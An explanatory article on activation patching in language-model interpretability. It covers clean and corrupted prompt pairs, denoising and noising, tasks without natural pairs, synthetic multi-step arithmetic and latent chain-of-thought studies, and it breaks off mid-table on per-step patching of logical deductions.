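# Causal interventions on language models when a task has no natural clean and corrupted prompts

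## What a clean and corrupted pair supplies, and which tasks lack one

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their internal computations. Simpler, observational methods show only that an internal value tends to accompany a certain answer. In patching, the researcher changes the value, so any change in the output must come from it.

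Most of the classic experiments use pairs of short, nearly identical prompts, where each prompt has its own one-word answer. Poem requests and long pieces of reasoning have no such partner. The missing parts differ from task to task, and they are easiest to see by comparison with a task that has them all.

### The parts of the model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass that list through a stack of layers. The running list at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. Each head and MLP reads from the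 residual stream and adds its output to what is already there. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. An activation is any intermediate value, such as one head's output or the whole residual stream at one layer and position.

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The paper traces this behaviour to a circuit,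 a set of components that together carry out a task, made up of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

### One patch, worked through

To patch, the researcher needs a second sentence: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". It differs from the first by one word, which changes the right answer to "John". The first sentence is the clean prompt, and the second is the corrupted prompt.

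The experiment takes three runs. The model first processes the clean prompt while the researcher stores its activations. It then processes the corrupted prompt, which gives a baseline. In the third run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with its stored clean value. Everything downstream recomputes as usual. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest and compares the results.

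The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Researchers then rescale it:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Recovery is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75, so patching that one activation restored three quarters of the logit difference lost to corruption.

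A patch that merely wrecks the output, leaving both names with equal logits, gives a logit difference of 0 and so a recovery of 0.5, even though it carries no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this false positive in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and advise looking at the two logits separately.

### Denoising and noising

The experiment above is an example of denoising, in which the researcher patches clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour. This tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. In noising, the researcher instead patches corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour, which tests whether an activation is necessary to keep it.

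These are not symmetric. For example, suppose a component C switches the right answer on and depends on two earlier components, A and B. The right answer is written as 1 and the wrong one as 0.

| C switches on if | Clean run | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, A denoised | Clean run, A noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B is clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the "and" circuit, denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted, while noising A breaks the behaviour. In the "or" circuit, denoising A restores the behaviour, while noising A has no effect because B is enough to produce it. A researcher who ran only one of the two experiments would miss both A and B in one of these circuits.

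The "or" case occurs in real models. Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which take over the copying when the regular name movers are disabled. This compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so noising the original head still has a measurable effect, but one much smaller than the head's normal contribution.

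Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, have since put the gap between the two directions into a formula. The effect that noising measures equals the effect that denoising measures plus an interaction term:

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{noised}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where Y is the output measure in each of the four runs. For the "and" row of the table it comes to 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for the "or" row to 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Real heads can come close to these extremes. One name mover head in GPT-2 small had a denoising effect of 2.575 on the logit difference and an interaction of −2.281, which left a noising effect of only 0.294. By denoising it was the most important of all 144 heads, and by noising it ranked twelfth.

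They also proved that the interaction is small when the two prompts put the model into similar states, which matters for tasks without a natural pair. They ranked heads by both methods and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.996 for sentences that differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, and 0.919 for the John and Mary sentences with the names swapped. When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, it fell to 0.509, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. The list of important components therefore depends more on the direction of patching when the prompts are less closely matched.

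The closest pair is not always the best one. Some heads in the circuit only detect that a name has been repeated, and both sentences of a swapped pair contain a repetition. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that four such heads drop out of the top 26 under the swap, though one ranks second when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. A negative interaction also doesn't prove that another head can stand in for the first. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. The "and/or" picture is a good first guide to why the two directions give different results, but not a full explanation.

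### What a good pair supplies

A good pair first of all supplies a controlled difference. The John and Mary prompts are both in English and about a shop, and both call for a name. The parts of the model that handle these shared features behave the same way in both runs, so patching them changes nothing, however essential they are. The experiment finds only the parts that tell one name from the other. A different pair would pick out different parts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that register the language.

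The pair also gives aligned token positions. Patching copies the activation at, say, the tenth token of one prompt into the tenth token of the other, which makes sense only if that token plays the same role in both. Averaging over many sentences requires the roles to match across all of them. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and marked five roles by hand, including the indirect object, the two mentions of the subject and the final token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that outside templates, examples differ in length and the same position can mean different things in different examples.

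The pair also supplies the replacement activation. Because this activation comes from a real sentence, it is in-distribution, meaning that the later layers receive the kind of input they received in training.

Finally, the researcher knows the right answer to each prompt, and each answer is a single token. The logit difference depends on both facts. It also cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a head that predicts only that some name is coming. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same sentences for much the same reasons: one-token answers are easy to score, and the template varies along controlled dimensions.

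Even when a task has a known answer, the model may fail to produce it. In *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), only 65 of the 21,919 factual prompts intended for patching passed the check that the model knew the fact. The study therefore used KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, on the model's whole next-token prediction. KL divergence doesn't require a right answer, but it registers every change in the prediction, relevant or not.

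### How much the choice of corruption and measure matters

Early patching papers each tended to use their own methods for corrupting prompts and scoring patches. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran the first systematic comparison of these methods, using denoising on models of up to six billion parameters. One way to corrupt a prompt was to add random noise to the model's internal representation of the key words, which requires no second prompt. The other was to swap the key words for similar ones, as in the John and Mary pair.

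Corrupting prompts with noise and with word swaps gave different results on the same model. Earlier work that used noise on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL had found a sharp peak of importance in the early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda built 145 matched pairs of facts and repeated the experiment with word swaps. The peak was two to five times as high under noise as under swaps, where it hardly stood out. On the John and Mary task, the two methods identified different sets of attention heads.

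The researchers suspected that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in ordinary text, and they offer evidence they call tentative. On clean sentences, the name mover heads place 0.58 of their attention on the right name. A swap preserves this pattern with the names exchanged, but noise splits the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When the researchers restored the heads that normally guide the name movers, recovery was complete after a swap (1.04) but only 0.49 after noise. This suggests that the noise removed the information and also damaged the mechanism that reads it.

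The results also depended on the measure and on which words the researchers corrupted. GPT-2 small has two heads that push against the right answer, and the researchers found both using logit difference but only one using probability. The right name already had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a head that lowers it further can barely change the measurement. The researchers found at most one of the three name movers when they altered the second mention of the subject, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they altered the first two names instead.

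All of this happened on tasks that have a good clean and corrupted pair. When a researcher has to improvise a corruption for a harder task, the results will probably depend at least as much on the choice of corruption.

### Three kinds of task without a natural pair

The online tutorial *Activation Patching* (Tsugrii, 2025) briefly lists three kinds of task for which a clean and corrupted pair is hard to construct: creative generation, which has no single correct output; open-ended reasoning, which has many valid paths; and multi-step tasks, where it is unclear which step to corrupt. The method fails for a different reason in each, and that reason determines which substitute might work.

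Creative writing differs from the other tasks because paired prompts are often easy to write, but the responses are hard to score and align. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) pairs an instruction to respond in prose with an instruction to respond in verse, and the two differ by one token. No line of verse is the correct one, so there is no counterpart to the "Mary" logit, and no single token determines whether the whole reply is in verse. The paper's method therefore scores whole responses. Patching inside the text is also a problem because the positions don't align. The ninth word of a poem, for example, has no corresponding word in a paragraph of prose.

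Sometimes the data include two contrasting replies. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses a reply that people preferred as the clean input and one they liked less as the corrupted input. This works because a reward model gives a finished reply a single score, regardless of its length, while a model that writes the reply doesn't produce such a score.

In open-ended reasoning, the link between a patch and the model's conclusion is unreliable. Suppose a patch removes the idea a model was about to use in a proof. The model may reach the same result by another route, and the measurement will then be the same as if the patched component did nothing. This is the "or" circuit again, with whole lines of argument in place of A and B. It is just as easy to overestimate an effect, because a patch may change the wording of every sentence, and so produce a large KL divergence,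 while leaving the argument intact. Building the corrupted prompt is uncertain too, since altering a premise does not guarantee a different conclusion, let alone one that the researcher can name in advance.

A multi-step task can have a one-token answer but no clean and corrupted pair that isolates its early steps. For example, a word problem might ask how many pens are left if three boxes hold four pens each and Ana gives five pens away. The answer is 12 − 5 = 7. Changing "three" to "two" makes the answer 8 − 5 = 3, but this changes both the product and the remainder, so a patch that restores 7 might have restored the multiplication, the subtraction, or just the finished answer on its way to the output. Changing "five" to "six" instead leaves the multiplication identical in both runs, so patching cannot detect it. Both pairs are valid, but neither isolates the multiplication. No pair can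 change an early step alone, because every later step depends on it.

Patching is harder when the model writes out a chain of thought, the reasoning text before a final answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) observes that standard patching intervenes at a single fixed position, whereas written reasoning spans many tokens of different kinds. The study therefore takes head outputs from each token of the reasoning and inserts them, one at a time, into a run without reasoning, just after the words "The answer is". The results for individual tokens were noisy, so the study averaged them by part of speech. This reduces the noise, but an average over all the verbs in a solution can't be traced to a particular step. The procedure is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per token position on one graphics processor, or roughly two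 and a half hours for a 300-token solution.

### When the model reads its own output

Long outputs also make it harder to isolate a patch's effect, whatever the task. A transformer generates text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. This doesn't matter in the John and Mary example, because the experiment ends at the first predicted word. But suppose the model is writing a poem, and a patch leads it to write "storm" where the unpatched run has "calm". Any later difference between the two runs is partly due to the patch and partly due to the model continuing from "storm", as it would if a person had typed the word. After a sentence or two, token positions in the two runs also no longer correspond, so the runs can't be compared position by position.

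Teacher forcing removes the drift by feeding the same fixed text to both runs and reading the probabilities the model assigns, without letting it write anything. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) uses this method to compare two diverging continuations. It copies the residual stream from one into the other, forces the same six tokens after both, and computes how much of the original divergence between their predictions the patch removes. For Qwen, Phi and Llama models, with eight prompts each, the best patch removed all of it. That figure is a maximum over every layer and many positions, so, as the paper cautions, it shows that a strong causal route exists somewhere, not that every layer takes part. The measurement also covers only six tokens that the researchers chose, not what the patched model would have written by itself, which is usually what people care about in creative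 work.

### What can stand in for the pair

Tsugrii recommends three substitutes: ablation, synthetic tasks with known structure, and work on sub-components of the task. Each gives up something different.

Ablation doesn't need a second prompt. The researcher switches a component off, for instance by setting its output to zero, and sees what the model can no longer do. One version, *Causal Head Gating* (2025), learns how far to turn each head up or down and runs on any text dataset, without templates or labelled answers. But ablation loses the controlled comparison that a pair provides, because removing a head removes everything it was doing, not only its part in the task. Real prompts may also never produce an output of zero, and *reward-lens*, which offers zero ablation for cases with no contrasting pair, describes it as out-of-distribution by construction.

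When a whole task has no natural clean and corrupted pair, a researcher can sometimes construct one for a smaller part of it. For example, a researcher who can't patch a whole word problem may still be able to patch the multiplication inside it, using two prompts whose products are known. The result applies only to the multiplication, not to how the model decided to multiply.

A synthetic task can have both the pair and the multi-step structure, because the researcher designs the problem and knows every intermediate result in advance. The pair can then meet all the requirements at every step. It is uncertain, though, whether a model that solves the artificial problem in a certain way does anything similar with a natural one.

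## Synthetic tasks with known intermediate steps

In a synthetic task, a researcher generates the problems from fixed rules, usually with a short program. The researcher can use these rules to create a clean and corrupted pair of prompts and to predict every intermediate value.

### A three-step sum

Consider the problem a = 7 + 9, b = a − 4, c = b + 15, where the model has to give c. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so results outside 0 to 22 wrap around by adding or subtracting 23. The value of a is 16, b is 12, and c is 27, which wraps to 4. Wrapping keeps every number small enough to be a single token.

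| Change to the prompt | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 7 becomes 10 | 19 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 becomes 9 | 16 | 7 | 22 |
| 15 becomes 20 | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| 7 becomes 10 and 4 becomes 9 | 19 | 10 | 2 |
| 7 becomes 10 and 4 becomes 7 | 19 | 12 | 4 |

Changing one number alters the step that uses it and every later step, as in the word problem about pens. Changing two numbers avoids this. In the last row, the larger subtraction cancels the increase in the starting value, so a changes while b and c stay the same.

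Suppose the model works step by step and stores b at the end of the second equation. A researcher patches the activation there from an altered run into the original run. If the altered prompt makes b equal to 10, the answer should change from 4 to 2. If the altered prompt leaves b at 12, the patch should not change the answer, even though two numbers in the prompt differ. In that case, patching the place that stores a should still change the answer to 7, because the patch supplies 19 and the steps in the original prompt still subtract 4 and add 15. Neither prompt has 7 as its answer, so the model is unlikely to produce it by accident.

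A model could also get the right answer without computing a or b, by adding the printed numbers with their signs (7 + 9 − 4 + 15). In that case no activation holds the value 12, and the predictions above fail. Patching can therefore distinguish the two methods even though their accuracy is the same.

### A model that learned to calculate in order

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chained sums of this type, with one to five steps. Each step after the first combines the previous variable with a new number by addition or subtraction, modulo 23. The model has to answer without writing out any working.

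High accuracy would prove little if the model could remember part of the calculation. Suppose the training data contain f = 1 + 2, s = 3 − f, and a test problem begins a = 1 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = b + 5. A model that remembers the training chain only has to do the last addition. Lin and colleagues therefore compared problems as templates, ignoring the variable names, and removed every test template whose earlier calculations, beyond the first step, also appeared in training. They generated 25,000 training templates for each length from two to five steps, and included every possible one-step sum. They filled in each template with two sets of letters, because a model that saw only one set generalised poorly.

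The model solved every test problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although its training data contained no problems of either length.

To find out how, the researchers patched activations from an altered run into the original run, which is noising, on 100 problems. They measured how much the logit of the right answer r fell:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{clean}}(r) - \text{logit}_{\text{patched}}(r)}{\text{logit}_{\text{clean}}(r)}$$

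This measure works even when both prompts have the same answer, unlike the logit difference, which can't be used for the last row of the table. Its values have no fixed scale, since only differences between logits affect the model's probabilities. They are useful for comparing one location with another, but a value of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the calculation happens there. Three different measures gave similar maps here, so the choice mattered less than in Zhang and Nanda's experiments.

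Patching one layer and position at a time had little effect, so the researchers patched blocks of two layers by two tokens. When they changed the first number in the problem, the effects clustered at the end of each equation and moved to deeper layers with each step. This is what one would expect if the model finishes each step before using its result in the next, but it doesn't show what the activations contain.

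To test what the activations contain, the researchers changed numbers in the first two steps, sometimes altering the result of the second step and sometimes keeping it the same (last two rows of the table). The patching effect continued into the third step when the result changed, but faded between the second and third steps when the result stayed the same. The activations there therefore carry mainly the result rather than the numbers that produced it.

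A separate experiment limited how far back each token could attend. Each equation takes up six tokens. With a six-token window, the model could no longer solve the problems, but accuracy recovered quickly when the window reached back into the previous equation. This quick recovery suggests that the model failed because it lacked the previous result, not just because the restriction disrupted it.

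### When the equations come in a different order

The model's training data always listed the equations in the order of calculation, so the variable in each one always referred to the equation just before it. Lin and colleagues trained another model on the same problems with the equations shuffled. It solved all the two-step problems but only about 40% of the five-step ones.

On shuffled five-step problems, the model was right 90% of the time when no equation subtracted a variable, as in b = 3 − a, and 9% of the time when one did. With two or more such equations, accuracy was 3% or less, about the same as guessing among 23 values. Subtracting a constant, as in b = a − 3, caused no trouble.

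This fits the shortcut of adding the printed numbers with their signs. The shortcut works in any order when b = a − 3, because the numbers used to compute a keep their signs. When b = 3 − a, all of those signs have to flip, so the model has to identify which numbers were used to compute a.

Patching supports this explanation. The researchers trained a larger GPT-2 model from pretrained weights because the models trained from scratch were too inaccurate. On three-step problems with no subtracted variable, only the number tokens and the output position affected the answer. When the second step subtracted a variable, that variable's token mattered too. The model therefore seems to look up variables only when it has to.

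The rarity of the hard problems may also explain part of the result, but it can't explain all of it. A quarter of the later steps in the training data subtract a variable, so only about one five-step problem in 256 does so in all four later steps. The larger model's accuracy on those problems, in forward order, rose from 5% to 25% when the researchers doubled the number of templates, and to 47% with 500,000 five-step templates. But the same combinations were just as rare for the model that saw the equations in order, and its accuracy hardly depended on them. The order of the equations in training seems to have determined whether the model learned to calculate step by step.

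### An earlier example: finding a path through a tree

Before the experiments on sums, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) had already changed an input while holding an intermediate value fixed. Their paper, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studies a model that finds paths through trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes branching out from a root. The prompt lists the connections in the tree, then a goal and the root, and the model has to name the nodes on the path between them. The model had six layers with one attention head each, and gave the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

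To choose its first move, the model has to know which branch leads to the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it works backwards:

1. The first layer combines the two ends of each connection at one token position, and copies the goal to the final position.
2. Each later layer looks up the node above the current one, starting from the goal. With five layers left, the model can climb five connections.
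3. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at token positions that it no longer needs, which the researchers call register tokens, and joins them at the end.
4. If this still isn't enough, the last two layers favour nodes next to the current position that have further branches below them.

The main test was causal scrubbing, in which a researcher replaces an activation with one from a different input that should contain the same information. If the model climbs one connection per layer, the head in layer 3 should find the node two connections above the goal. The researchers replaced that head's output with its output on another tree with the same node in that place. They then measured how much of the model's performance survived:

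$$\text{performance kept} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here L is the average prediction error, and the random baseline treats every token as equally likely. For paths of up to five connections, the result was close to 100%. Unlike ordinary patching, which shows that an activation matters, this test checks a claim about what the activation contains.

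The researchers tested the register tokens by replacing their activations with ones from an unrelated tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four connections, a minimal effect at five and a large effect beyond that. The explanation is less complete for long paths, where the heads in the last two layers no longer fit the climbing account and the predictions don't depend only on the stored partial paths.

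### Reasoning steps that aren't words

Some newer models reason in vectors instead of text, which is called latent chain of thought. At each step the model produces a vector and uses it as its next input, without turning it into a word. This is faster than writing out the reasoning, but nobody can read the steps. A synthetic task is especially useful for studying these models because the researcher knows which values the vectors should contain.

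Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI, a method that trains one network in two roles. As the teacher, the network writes out every intermediate value. As the student, it produces a fixed number of vectors, six in this case, and then answers. Training also pushes the student's internal state just before the answer to resemble the teacher's. The main model had three layers with two attention heads each.

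The task starts with the first input, then repeatedly multiplies by the next input and adds 1:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For example, the inputs 3, 7 and 4 give an intermediate value of 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 and an answer of 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which is 39 modulo 50. The run on these inputs is the clean run. For the corrupted run, the researchers double one input, again modulo 50. Doubling the 7 changes the intermediate value to 43 and the answer to 23. Doubling the 4 changes only the answer, to 27.

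They then patch clean activations into the corrupted run and calculate the lift:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{patched}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Accuracy here is how often the model gives the original answer. It is 100% in the clean run because the researchers kept only problems that the model solves. It can be above zero in the corrupted run because corruption doesn't always change the answer. For example, the inputs 5, 2 and 5 give 6, and doubling the 2 still gives 6. If corrupted accuracy is 10% and a patch raises it to 82%, the lift is 72/90, or 0.8. Unlike recovery of the logit difference, lift doesn't increase when a patch merely weakens the wrong answer. It also doesn't reflect improvements too small to change the answer.

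With three inputs, when the last input was wrong, patching the reasoning vectors had no effect, but patching the position just before the answer could restore accuracy completely. The last input therefore bypasses the reasoning vectors. When the middle input was wrong, patching the start of the reasoning restored most or all of the accuracy, so the intermediate value passes through there.

Liang and Pan checked this in two other ways. They inserted an activation from one problem into another with the same last input but a different intermediate value. If that activation determines the intermediate value, the model should give the answer to the problem the activation came from. They also prevented the answer position from attending to any of the reasoning positions except one.

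| Position | Lift when the middle input is corrupted | Swap produces the other problem's answer | Accuracy when the answer can read only this reasoning position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the reasoning | up to 100% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | about 80% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Vector 2 | about 70% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Vector 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 0% | 0% | 28% |

Patching the opening marker affects the answer because the model recomputes all six vectors from it. The answer position reads those vectors and gets almost nothing directly from the marker. By contrast, vector 5 contains enough information for the model to answer almost half of the problems, yet replacing it has no effect when the earlier vectors are available, probably because the information is redundant, as in the "or" circuit.

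These results also show that reading a value from an activation is not enough to tell how much the model uses it. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation, to see which token that activation would predict. The correct intermediate value was readable in all six vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. These readings alone could suggest that the model uses all six equally.

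### Why longer problems gave a different result

With four inputs, the model usually formed both intermediate values in turn, although in some training runs only the later one was visible. With five or more inputs, usually only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, could be read from the vectors. This was still true with 32 inputs, and giving the model up to 20 reasoning vectors didn't make it work through more of the steps.

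Liang and Pan attribute this partly to the task. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can produce only five different results, so ten different starting values lead to each one. After such a step, the model can complete the rest of the task without keeping track of which of the ten it started from. In general, if the multiplier and the modulus have a greatest common divisor d, each result comes from exactly d starting values, so the step preserves all the information only when d is 1.

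With a modulus of 50, only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers preserve all the information. The chance that the last three multiplications all preserve it is (20/49)³, or about 7%, so the model can often ignore much of the early calculation. With a prime modulus, no step loses information, and the model has to keep track of the whole calculation.

The model did much worse with prime moduli. Its accuracy, averaged over problems of up to 32 inputs, was 44% with a modulus of 50 and 91% with 48, but below 9% with the primes 41, 43 and 47. The last intermediate value also disappeared from the vectors. Primality alone does not explain the low accuracy, however, since accuracy was only 17% with 46 and 20% with 49, neither of which is prime.

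To check that the cause wasn't specific to multiplication, the researchers built a task with 50 states and eight operations, and controlled how many of the operations merged different states. On long problems, again only the last intermediate state was readable when some operations merged states, and no intermediate state was readable when none of them did. This is good evidence that lost information matters, at least for CODI on artificial tasks.

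Researchers building these tasks should also consider whether the steps lose information. If they do, changing an early value may not affect the answer, and a model may not need to learn the early steps. Lin and colleagues' sums avoid this problem because two different values stay different when the same number is added to or subtracted from both.

### Removing a latent step on ordinary questions

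Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied CODI and a similar method, Coconut, on questions whose latent steps have no known values. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The models were versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 (one billion parameters) and Qwen3 (four billion), each trained to use six latent steps.

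The study describes the reasoning as a structural causal model, a set of equations that state which variables each variable depends on. If x is the question, h₁ to h₆ are the latent steps and y is the answer, then, leaving out random sampling:

$$h_t = f_t(h_1,\ldots,h_{t-1},x), \qquad y = g(h_1,\ldots,h_6,x)$$

Each step can depend on the question and all the earlier steps. The researchers set one step to zero, kept the earlier steps unchanged, and let the model recompute the later ones. They counted how often the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

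On the maths problems, removing one step changed around 10 to 20% of answers in several models, and more in some cases. On the everyday questions, it usually changed fewer than 10%. Some steps mattered more than others, and in several models the middle ones mattered most. The stronger models depended less on any single step.

As with any zero ablation, part of the effect could come from giving the model an unnatural input. Li and colleagues tried five other replacements, including the average vector for that step, and found similar patterns across the steps in the CODI version of Llama. This makes it less likely that the zeros created the pattern, though the size of the effect depended on the replacement.

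They also measured how removing one step changed the model's prediction of the correct answer when it stopped at a later step. In models that write out their reasoning, most of the influence ran from each step to the next. In the latent models, more of the influence skipped steps, often running from an early step to a late one. The third step of a latent chain therefore may not correspond to the third line of a written solution.

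The experiments show that answers sometimes depend on particular latent steps, but they don't show what those steps represent. If zeroing step 3 changes an answer from 42 to 35, the researcher has no predicted value to compare with 35. On Liang and Pan's task, the researcher knows which wrong answer to expect from a swap, so the swap can show that a vector carries a particular intermediate value.

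### Does the mechanism exist in a general model?

The main objection to synthetic tasks is that a small model trained on one task may solve it in a way that a general language model wouldn't. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether large language models find paths by the same method. Their model had one token for a node at the start of a connection and another for the same node at the end, a distinction that ordinary text doesn't provide.

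*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports on small models trained only on the John and Mary task. They solved it by adding the outputs of two heads, whereas GPT-2 small uses a circuit of 26 heads that pass information along in several stages. The small models' solution therefore does not show how GPT-2 small does the task.

Small models that learn the same task can also use different mechanisms. Liang and Pan trained standard transformers, without latent steps, on their multiplication problems. A three-layer model formed every intermediate value in order, while a five-layer model showed almost no trace of them. The mechanism also depends on how a model produces its answer. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses the tree task for models that feed each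 reasoning step back in as input. These models can solve the task with a single layer, in which case they can't be climbing one connection per layer.

A mechanism found on one version of a task may not explain the same model's behaviour on another version. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models, and tested whether the circuit found on each variant also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one transferred in 86, and neither transferred in seven. Those seven pairs are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms. In the 86 pairs, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

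Some evidence does suggest that small models can be informative about large ones. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used circuits from smaller models to predict circuits in larger ones, across two model families and six tasks. The predicted components often accounted for the larger model's behaviour, sometimes better than those found by analysing that model directly. But a smaller model from the same family is much more similar to the larger model than a model trained only on modular sums is.

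Lin and colleagues tested the objection by giving three-step sums to four general models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They told the models to answer without showing their working. As with the small model, subtracted variables caused far more errors than shuffled equations. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The researchers found a similar pattern when they rewrote the sums as questions about apples, where Claude's accuracy fell from 98% to 35%.

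The researchers conclude that the large models probably use the same shortcut. Their shared, unusual weakness is some evidence for this, particularly since the small model that calculated in order didn't have it. But the researchers didn't patch the large models, and two different mechanisms can fail on the same problems. Pretraining also seems to make a difference. After further training on the shuffled sums, a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 61% of the shuffled five-step problems in which every later step subtracted a variable, compared with 2% for the small model trained from scratch.

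For latent reasoning, the results on ordinary questions only partly match those on synthetic tasks. Some steps matter more than others in both settings. On Liang and Pan's task, the earliest vectors mattered most, and replacing the first one changed 97.5% of answers. On the maths problems, the middle steps were often more important, and removing one changed far fewer answers. Researchers therefore can't assume that the same locations will matter in a general model. But the tasks, models and replacements all differed, so these results don't show that the synthetic finding is wrong.

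The evidence so far supports treating a result from a synthetic task as a hypothesis about general models, and the prompts needed to test it are already written. If a general model can do the sums, the most direct test is to run the same prompt pairs through it, including those that change the numbers but keep an intermediate value fixed. If it can't, researchers have to patch a pretrained model on tasks closer to ordinary text, such as deductions and word problems.

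## Deductions and word problems patched one step at a time

Researchers can construct a clean and corrupted pair for a single step of a deduction, even though the whole deduction has no natural pair. They give the model the problem and the written reasoning up to that step, then create a second version that changes only the fact or rule the step depends on. The model predicts only one token from each version.

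This avoids the problem with the pens example (3 × 4 − 5), where changing "three" to "two" altered both the multiplication and the subtraction. If the text stops at "The number of pens in the boxes is", the next number should be 12 with "three" and 8 with "two", and a patch that restores the 12 can't have done so by restoring the subtraction. To study the subtraction, the researcher adds the 12 to the supplied text and changes the number of pens Ana gives away. Both runs read a fixed text, as in teacher forcing, so they can't diverge by generating different steps.

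### A separate corruption for each choice

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applies this strategy to logical deductions in Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and two sizes of Qwen3. A program generates each problem, which consists of 8 to 18 facts and if-then rules about letters of the alphabet. The prompt includes a few solved examples, and the model solves the problem in the same compact notation. At each step it lists the known facts, picks one or more of them as premises, names a rule and writes the new fact.

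The researchers first recorded the probability the models gave to each token in the correct reasoning for 50 prompts, and counted any token below 0.8 as uncertain. Most of the uncertain tokens involved choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, or choosing a rule. Punctuation, copies of the known facts and the conclusion usually had high probabilities. A low probability doesn't always mean that a choice is hard, because the probability may be split between several valid premises.

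A small problem shows how the corruptions work. The facts are A and G, and the question is whether J is true.

- Rule 1: if A, then D.
- Rule 2: if B, then E.
- Rule 3: if G, then F.
- Rule 4: if D, then J.
- Rule 5: if C and H, then K.

In simplified notation, the reasoning begins "Known: A, G. Use A with rule 1 to get D." The researchers built a different corrupted prompt for each choice:

| Choice | Change in the corrupted prompt | Clean next token | Corrupted next token | Head roles |
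|---|---|---|---|---|
| First premise | Fact A becomes B | A | B | Read fact, select premise |
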